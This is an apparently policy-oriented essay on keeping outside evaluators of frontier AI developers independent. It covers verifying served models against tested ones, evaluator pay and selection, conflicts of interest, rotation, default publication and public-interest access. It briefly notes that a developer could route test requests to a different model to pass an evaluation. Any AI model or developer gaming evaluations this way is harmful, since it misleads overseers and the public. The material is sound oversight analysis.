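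An evaluator who uses a developer's API sees only what the developer's servers return. The servers might send some requests to a cheaper model or apply an undisclosed filter. This could happen by mistake, or the developer could do it deliberately to pass a test.

An evaluator could build the kind of statistical signature that Brundage and colleagues suggest by asking the tested model and the public product the same questions many times and comparing their answers. Suppose the tested model answers "yes" to one question 60% of the time and the public product 50%. Chance could easily explain that gap if each gave 50 answers, but almost certainly not if each gave 1,000. The evaluator should hide these questions among ordinary ones and use an account that the developer doesn't recognise, because otherwise the developer could give them special treatment. The developer should be able to explain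 a difference, but it wouldn't prove deception, because the public product may have other instructions or filters.

For a stricter check, the developer gives the evaluator a hash of the weights before testing, and someone working inside the company later calculates the hash of the model that customers use. If the two match, the weights are the same. An enclave could do the same check without a visit. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators also need continued access to the old version after the developer releases a new one, so that others can repeat a disputed test.

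If a tool returns only totals, a researcher could test it by mixing in 1,000 conversations with known answers. If the tool labelled 800 of them correctly, its accuracy on similar conversations would be about 80%, give or take 2.5 points. This test wouldn't reveal whether the company had left embarrassing conversations out of the sample. An evaluator inside the company would also have to inspect the code that selected the sample.

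None of these checks helps if the developer refuses to run a request. The evaluator can then only tell readers what it asked for and didn't get, if its contract allows that.

### Vetting, logs and work for rivals

Among other ordinary precautions, RUSI recommends that companies screen evaluators, give them only the access they need and make their accounts expire automatically. It also recommends contracts that require evaluators to report breaches and destroy data when the work ends. These measures are cheap compared with enclaves and would have prevented many familiar kinds of leak. But they still favour large evaluators, because a university team of three can't hire security staff. Common standards would help small groups, which could prepare once instead of negotiating new terms with every company.

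RUSI also wants developers to log evaluators' sessions and review their requests for signs of theft. But a developer could use the logs to track what evaluators are testing. To prevent this, an independent body could hold the logs and open them only if there were grounds for suspicion, though the developer might then notice a theft too late.

An evaluator can keep one company's secrets from another by using separate teams. METR had access to internal models from four competing developers during its Frontier Risk Report, and its rules restrict each model to the people working on it. But whoever writes a joint report has to read work from all the teams, and so learns something about all four companies.

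The companies have discussed a stricter option, which is to stop evaluators from working for rivals. Suppose only 12 people in the world can test for a certain danger, and they work in three teams of four, with each assignment taking three months. They could complete 12 assignments a year. If they had to wait nine months before moving to a competitor, they could cover only three companies a year. Evaluators could avoid the wait by staying at one company, but they would then depend on a single developer for their work. A narrower rule would apply the wait only to people who had seen training methods or similar secrets, and let those who had read only incident logs move freely.

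## Which rules on pay, selection and publication keep overseers independent?

Running evaluations on a company's own machines protects the company's secrets, but the company still decides whom to invite, what they may study and whether they can come back. In the autumn of 2026, evaluators and developers both proposed ways to limit that control.

AEF-1, a standard written by evaluators themselves (Stosz and colleagues, 2025), sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group that Conrad Stosz of Transluce chairs, according to NPR. In September 2026 more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on embedded evaluation. They want evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. On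 14 October METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters.

OpenAI's own principles, from September, are fairly close to these. OpenAI said that assessors should control their findings and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. It also said that the two sides should agree on scope and access before testing starts, which lets a company turn down an awkward question in advance. Employees can usually follow a problem wherever it leads, and METR wants access comparable to what "an employee studying similar questions would typically have", in a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

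None of these documents binds a developer.

### Access that a company can't withdraw

A legal right of access would stop a developer from punishing an evaluator for a harsh report by ending the relationship. METR and Redwood admitted that worrying about whether they would be invited back affected how they wrote up the Hugging Face attack.

The EU has gone furthest in this direction. When its rules on model evaluations were still in draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of AI, welcomed their explicit mention of model weights and employee-level access. The institute expected that naming these would prevent long legal battles over what the Commission may demand. But any such list can go out of date, and legislators can't foresee which records will matter after the next accident.

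In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose a way to settle these questions as they arise. The evaluator would record each request and the reason for it. A company that objects would have to offer an alternative, and if the two sides couldn't agree, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest that evaluators get any additional information they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with them.

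The best objection is that a company can obey such a law without being helpful. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's Auditor General asked for data about software that the state's unemployment agency used. The agency depended on an outside developer for the data and failed to provide it credibly, completely or on time, which delayed the audits. Kalkar and colleagues suggest letting evaluators return a formal finding of "insufficient evidence", so that a company can't get a clean report because records are missing. This would work only if regulators or customers counted such a finding against the company.

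### Who picks the evaluator

A developer that chooses its own evaluators can pick those who worry least. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a fund administrator choose instead, and that this administrator be separate from the officials who license evaluators. Evaluators would submit plans, and a committee would check their skills, security and conflicts of interest before comparing prices. If several were good enough, assignments could rotate among them. Companies could advise on technical requirements but not vote.

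The evidence for taking this choice away from the company is good by the standards of this field. The Gujarat trial changed how auditors were selected and paid at the same time, and they became much more honest. Some AI developers control which individuals assess them, as well as which organisations. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of an assessor's team. The company might use this power only to keep out security risks, but outsiders can't tell whom it has turned down or why.

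Kalkar and colleagues would still let a company challenge an evaluator who has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification. This is fair, but if only three groups can run a certain test, a company that wins two challenges has effectively picked the third. Someone other than the company should therefore rule on the challenges and publish the reasons.

Choosing evaluators by lot leaves the industry with no selector to lobby, but a pure lottery could assign biologists to test a model's hacking skills. Drawing only from qualified groups would avoid this, although somebody would still have to decide who qualifies.

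### Who pays

Kalkar and colleagues also want developers to pay a compulsory fee into a common fund, from which the administrator would pay evaluators. A lenient report would then no longer help an evaluator win its next contract. Their model is the board that oversees auditors of American public companies, which is funded by fees that companies must pay by law.

The cost would be small. Suppose the fund pays for 20 assessments a year at $1 million each and spends another $10 million on repeat tests and administration, for a total of $30 million. If a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue paid a third of that, its share would be $10 million, or about three cents per $100 of revenue.

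Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a similar pool of voluntary company contributions, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing in the first money. A voluntary fund could start sooner, but the Forum's members are developers, and contributions might shrink after a year of bad reports. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has a milder version of this problem. Its initial $130 million is in a trust that Meta can't revoke, but the board needs further payments from Meta to continue.

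Compulsory fees can also give an industry influence. American drug companies have helped pay for the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, in exchange for review deadlines. Congress renews the system every five years, after the agency negotiates with the industry. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, though the agency disputed their analysis. A fund for AI evaluation would need a budget that companies can't renegotiate when they dislike the pace of evaluations.

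In Laffont and Tirole's model of capture, a supervisor should earn more for reporting damaging evidence. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid such bonuses, along with any payment that depends on a favourable result. A bonus for bad news would be risky because an AI evaluator has many ways to make an ambiguous result look alarming. The fund would instead pay for completed stages of the work. It would also keep a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block the repeats.

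Chowdhury runs an evaluation company, Humane Intelligence, which might benefit from such a fund. The proposal would bar both evaluators and developers from governing the fund.

### Shares and other business

Under AEF-1, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, people should not take part in evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. Someone with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 if their report lowered the price by 5%, which is probably more than they would earn from writing it. As described, the rule doesn't cover shares in a competitor, which would give an evaluator a reason to be too harsh.

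The rule is easy for most people to follow but awkward for former employees of AI companies, who are among the most capable evaluators and often can't easily sell their shares. An evaluation group could assign them to evaluate a different developer, but a small group might not have anyone else to take their place.

The open letter's signers also object to embedded evaluators doing other significant business with the company, Tom's Guide reports. Accenture is the obvious test case because it has a joint business group with Anthropic. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accounting offers a precedent. Since 2002, American law has barred financial auditors from selling their clients certain other services. Kalkar and colleagues would similarly bar evaluators from selling advice on how to fix the problems they find.

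A ban like this would exclude most large consulting firms, which could otherwise supply many of the people the field needs. It would also prevent some useful work, since whoever finds a fault often has a good idea of how to fix it. An evaluator could still explain a fault in detail without charging for the repair.

### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Replacing evaluators from time to time should weaken cultural capture. It also gives each team a reason to be careful, because the next team will read its reports.

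Research on financial auditors suggests that changing them often is a mistake. In 2004 Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy found that fraudulent accounts were more likely in an auditor's first three years with a client, with no evidence that long relationships made fraud more likely. New auditors may not yet know where to look. But companies that plan to cheat may also change auditors more often, so the finding doesn't prove that inexperience was the cause.

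The law can rotate people without replacing the organisation. In the United States, the partner who leads a company's audit must step down after five years, but the firm may stay. The American nuclear regulator normally limits its resident inspectors to seven years at one plant. AI companies change so fast that seven years would be far too long, but six months would barely be enough to learn the systems. Two or three years with overlapping teams seems a sensible guess, though nobody has tested it in AI.

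A cooling-off period meant to protect independence would stop an evaluator from joining a company soon after evaluating it. Charnock and colleagues discuss contractual cooling-off periods as a way to protect intellectual property, which would instead restrict moves to the company's rivals. An evaluator bound by both rules might be unable to work for any suitable employer for a year. The case for the independence rule is also rather weak, given what the nursing-home study found about bans on job moves. A short, paid wait for senior evaluators would cover the most troubling cases at a tolerable cost.

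### A second team

If two teams check the same claim, readers can compare the reports and are more likely to notice if one is lenient. Brundage and colleagues would have several independent teams examine the company only at their highest level of audit.

Adding a second or third team helps more when the teams differ from one another. Suppose each of three evaluators misses 30% of problems. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same problem only 2.7% of the time. But if 20% of problems lie in a blind spot they share, and each independently misses 12.5% of the rest, then each still misses 30% overall, and all three miss the same problem about 20% of the time.

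Shared blind spots are a realistic worry. Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva (2026), cited by Kalkar and colleagues, describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' employees and warn of an ideological monoculture. Adding a team from a different country or profession may therefore be more useful than adding another evaluator like METR.

Extra teams take up the company's time and expose its secrets to more people. Evidence from accountancy isn't encouraging either. France has long required many companies to have two auditors, and a 2013 review by Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues found limited evidence that joint audits improve quality and some evidence that they cost more. But joint auditors divide the work, so they often don't check the same thing twice. For AI, it would probably be better to have a second team test a few important claims from scratch.

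### Talking to staff

Besides the private interviews in METR's October proposal, Charnock and colleagues suggest questionnaires, attendance at meetings and access to internal messaging. They warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions elsewhere once evaluators can read their messages.

OpenAI's autumn dismissals show why promises of privacy may not reassure employees. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three dismissed researchers believe OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages. OpenAI disputed that account. Anthropic's official position is more open. It encourages employees to share information with METR as they would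 with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarizes reporting by TechCrunch.

Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* reports that 13 current and former staff of AI companies asked in June 2024 for an anonymous way to warn regulators and the public, and for a promise of no retaliation. California's SB 53 now protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. Outside evaluators aren't among those recipients, but adding state-approved ones would be a fairly small change to the law.

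Evaluators can also protect a source by asking everyone on the source's team the same questions. If they interview only the engineer who approached them, the company will know who talked, but it will have a harder time guessing if they interview all 12 members of the team. This takes more hours, and a detail that only one person knew could still identify the source.

The company's main objection is that an interview can spread gossip or trade secrets. Apollo's terms with OpenAI address gossip by requiring the company's confirmation or independent proof before publication. An evaluator could also guard against gossip by publishing a claim only when two people confirm it separately, without having to name them to the company.

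### Publishing by default

Under the contracts common in 2025, a report stayed private unless the developer approved its publication. Reversing this default would stop a developer from keeping a report private by doing nothing. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer would see each report first and could redact sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the redactions mattered.

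Some evaluators have already adopted part of this. SecureBio, which follows AEF-1, states that developers have no authority to redact its results to hide unfavourable findings. SecureBio itself decides which dangerous biological details to withhold, based on a set of material that models should refuse to provide, advice from academia, civil society and governments, or both. This is a good arrangement for dangerous information because the people deciding aren't trying to sell the model. But SecureBio also withholds protected intellectual property, and companies and evaluators often disagree about how much that covers.

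A list of permitted redactions needs narrow categories. "Commercially sensitive information" would be a poor category, since it could include almost anything that makes a company look bad. CNA says Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture from METR's embedded reports. If these are only examples, Anthropic could be allowed to remove more.

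Someone also has to settle disputes over what is cut from a report. Under Anthropic's terms, METR can object in public, but readers can't judge who is right because neither side may reveal the missing text. Kalkar and colleagues would give the complete report to the body that supervises evaluators, so at least one outsider could compare it with the published version. That body could rule on a few disputed cuts within days. If it needed longer, the evaluator could publish on time with the gaps marked.

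Publication can make companies assess themselves less candidly. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, from a US government report on AI accountability, warns that pressure to open up to outsiders may discourage rigorous self-examination. Charnock and colleagues point out that documents shared with evaluators may end up in court, which gives a company a reason not to write down its doubts. A rule could reduce this risk by requiring companies to keep certain records and to publish conclusions rather than every internal memo.

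### Listing what the evaluator couldn't see

Readers need to know which claims an evaluator could not check. METR often explains this already. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the types of material it had cut from its GPT-5 report: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026), METR also tries to mark where its conclusions depend on private evidence.

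A standard form would make such lists easier to compare. It could show what the evaluator requested, what it received, the company's reason for any refusal and the effect on the conclusions. Suppose the form recorded that an evaluator asked for all of a monitoring system's alerts from August and received only those from the last week of the month. A reader would then know not to rely on the evaluator's statement that alerts were rare.

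The form should list material that the evaluator received but nobody read properly, because complete access is of limited value if people read only a small fraction of what they receive. Mother Jones reports that METR and Redwood had so much to examine after the Hugging Face attack that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having significantly worse judgement than human researchers.

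This rule is probably the easiest to follow, since it takes a few hours and doesn't require the developer to disclose the withheld material. It can't cover evidence the evaluator never suspected existed. It also conflicts with METR's security training, where staff learn not to confirm that they lack access to something. Listing broad types of evidence, without codenames or counts, should avoid most of the conflict.

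### Giving a public-interest group the same information

In 1991, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed adding a third party to the relationship between a regulator and a company. Under "tripartism", a public-interest group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and has the same power as the regulator to take the company to court. At a chemical plant, for example, the group could be the workers' union, which would see the inspector's findings on a leaking valve and could sue the company if the inspector didn't pursue the matter.

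A company that wants silence then has to pay off two parties. In the earlier example from Laffont and Tirole's model, silence was worth 100 to the firm, every favour cost it twice what the recipient gained, and the supervisor needed a reward of 50 to report honestly. If two parties hold the same proof and the firm has to pay each separately, a reward of 25 each is enough, because matching both rewards would cost the firm 100, the full value of silence. Members of a group that exists to expose dangers may not need a reward.

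The group could be captured too, or could pursue its own cause at everyone else's expense. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed making the position contestable, so that a rival group can replace one that has grown too cosy or too extreme. This works better where several capable groups exist.

Some information about AI, such as a model's weights or a working method for making a pathogen, is too dangerous to give to an ordinary campaign group. But much of the information that shows whether a company kept its promises doesn't carry that danger. Approval dates, safety team staffing and response times to alerts could all go to a consumer group or a union of AI workers, if the recipient had a duty to protect trade secrets.

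Groups could nominate people with security clearance to review the dangerous remainder. British courts have a comparable system for secret evidence, in which a cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, represents somebody who isn't allowed to see it. Once the advocate has seen the evidence, the two can communicate only under heavy restrictions. A cleared biologist who represented a public-interest group would face the same problem. She could tell the group that she disagreed with the regulator but perhaps not why, and the government could end her role by withdrawing her clearance.

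The EU's scientific panel could do part of this job because the Commission can request information on its behalf. But the panel advises the regulator and can't sue anyone. Kalkar and colleagues' proposed system would give the public only general findings and a short statement about each evaluation, so it isn't tripartite either.

### Private regulators or a public inspectorate?

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2023. A government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and could cancel their licences.

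Dean Ball's 2025 version is voluntary. Developers that joined a government-approved private body would get some protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Both proposals rest partly on the fear that a single public agency would be easy to capture. If an industry wins over the only regulator, no other regulator can object, and a government that pays modest salaries will struggle to hire people who understand the technology. Private bodies could pay more, and one bad regulator wouldn't make the whole system fail.

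Critics answer that regulators who compete for clients will compete by being lenient. Kalkar and colleagues point out that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that didn't get the top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another. Hadfield and Clark expect the government's supervision to prevent this. Under Ball's scheme, a developer whose regulator lost its approval would presumably lose its legal protection too, which would give developers a reason to avoid a regulator known to be lax.

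This supervision is hardest where the harm is rare. Suppose strict private regulators allow a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and lenient ones allow 2%. After ten years, the strict regulators have a 90% chance of a clean record and the lenient ones have an 82% chance. The government can't tell them apart by their results. It would have to examine how they work, which requires its own experts, and private regulators were supposed to reduce the need for those.

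A public inspectorate would employ those experts directly. American nuclear regulation is one example. Inspectors work permanently at the plants with the same access as regular employees, and plant staff may not announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to. Industry fees cover nearly all of the regulator's budget, but the plants can't choose their inspectors.

Such an inspectorate for frontier AI could be small. Six inspectors at each of six developers would cost $18 million a year, assuming $500,000 per inspector, including overheads. This is nearly twice the American testing centre's 2026 budget, but very little for the industry. Recruiting the inspectors would be harder than funding them, because a government would have to exempt these jobs from its usual salary limits.

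The recordings from the New York Fed suggest that public employees with legal powers can also grow deferential. A public inspectorate is more exposed to politics too, since a new government can replace its head or cut its budget. For this reason, Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body that supervises evaluators might need protection from political shifts, funding restrictions and salary caps.

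Their proposal lies between the two. It keeps several private evaluators but takes away the developer's choice of evaluator, which removes most of the evaluators' reason to compete on leniency. The industry would then have a strong interest in who runs the fund, so some of the risk of capture would move to the fund. Current American laws don't go this far. California's SB 813, which passed in September 2026, creates an official designation for private evaluators but doesn't require developers to use them.

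A small public inspectorate that can also assign private specialists looks like the safer choice for the few frontier developers, because it would have legal access and wouldn't need to win clients. Thousands of other businesses only use AI, and private evaluators could cover far more of them than any agency could. Countries with weak or highly political civil services might reasonably prefer private bodies for frontier developers too.

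### When the rules conflict

Rotating evaluators makes it harder for them to grow close to a company, but it also removes them just as they learn where the problems are. Keeping written records and replacing one member at a time would preserve some of that knowledge, but also some of the first team's assumptions. A completely new team should therefore occasionally repeat an important test.

Strict rules on shares, outside business and job moves can leave so few eligible people that selection by lot becomes meaningless. Suppose ten people can test for a particular danger. If four own shares in the company and another three are waiting out a cooling-off period, only three can enter the draw. A regulator could publish a limited exemption for people with rare skills and pair each exempt person with a colleague who has no ties to the company.

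Hiding sources to protect staff also makes an evaluator's findings harder to check, because readers have to trust the evaluator much as they have to trust developers. The supervising body could privately confirm that the interviews took place and that they support the published claim.

| Rule | Channel it closes | Evidence | Main cost or objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access by law | Threat of losing access | Evaluators admit that the threat affects them | Companies can comply slowly and literally |
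| Selection by a third party or by lot | Inviting lenient evaluators | Gujarat trial, as part of a package | Few qualified groups; lobbying of the selector |
| Common fund | Hope of the next contract | Gujarat trial; bond ratings | Industry may bargain over the budget |
| Bans on shares and other business | Personal and corporate gain | Established practice in accountancy | Excludes experienced people and large firms |
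| Rotation | Friendship and shared assumptions | Mixed; new auditors may miss more | Loss of expertise |
| Cooling-off periods | Hope of a job | Weak | Shrinks a small field |
| Several evaluators | One team's leniency or mistakes | Limited in accountancy | More staff time; shared blind spots |
| Private interviews and protected channels | Incomplete records, fear of retaliation | Accounts from former staff | Leaks and claims that are hard to check |
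| Publication by default, with narrow redactions | Burying or trimming bad news | METR's disputes over redactions | Companies may write less down |
| List of unseen evidence | Selective disclosure | METR's practice | Can't include unknown evidence |
| Tripartism | A quiet deal between company and regulator | Mostly theoretical | Dangerous information; the group may be captured |
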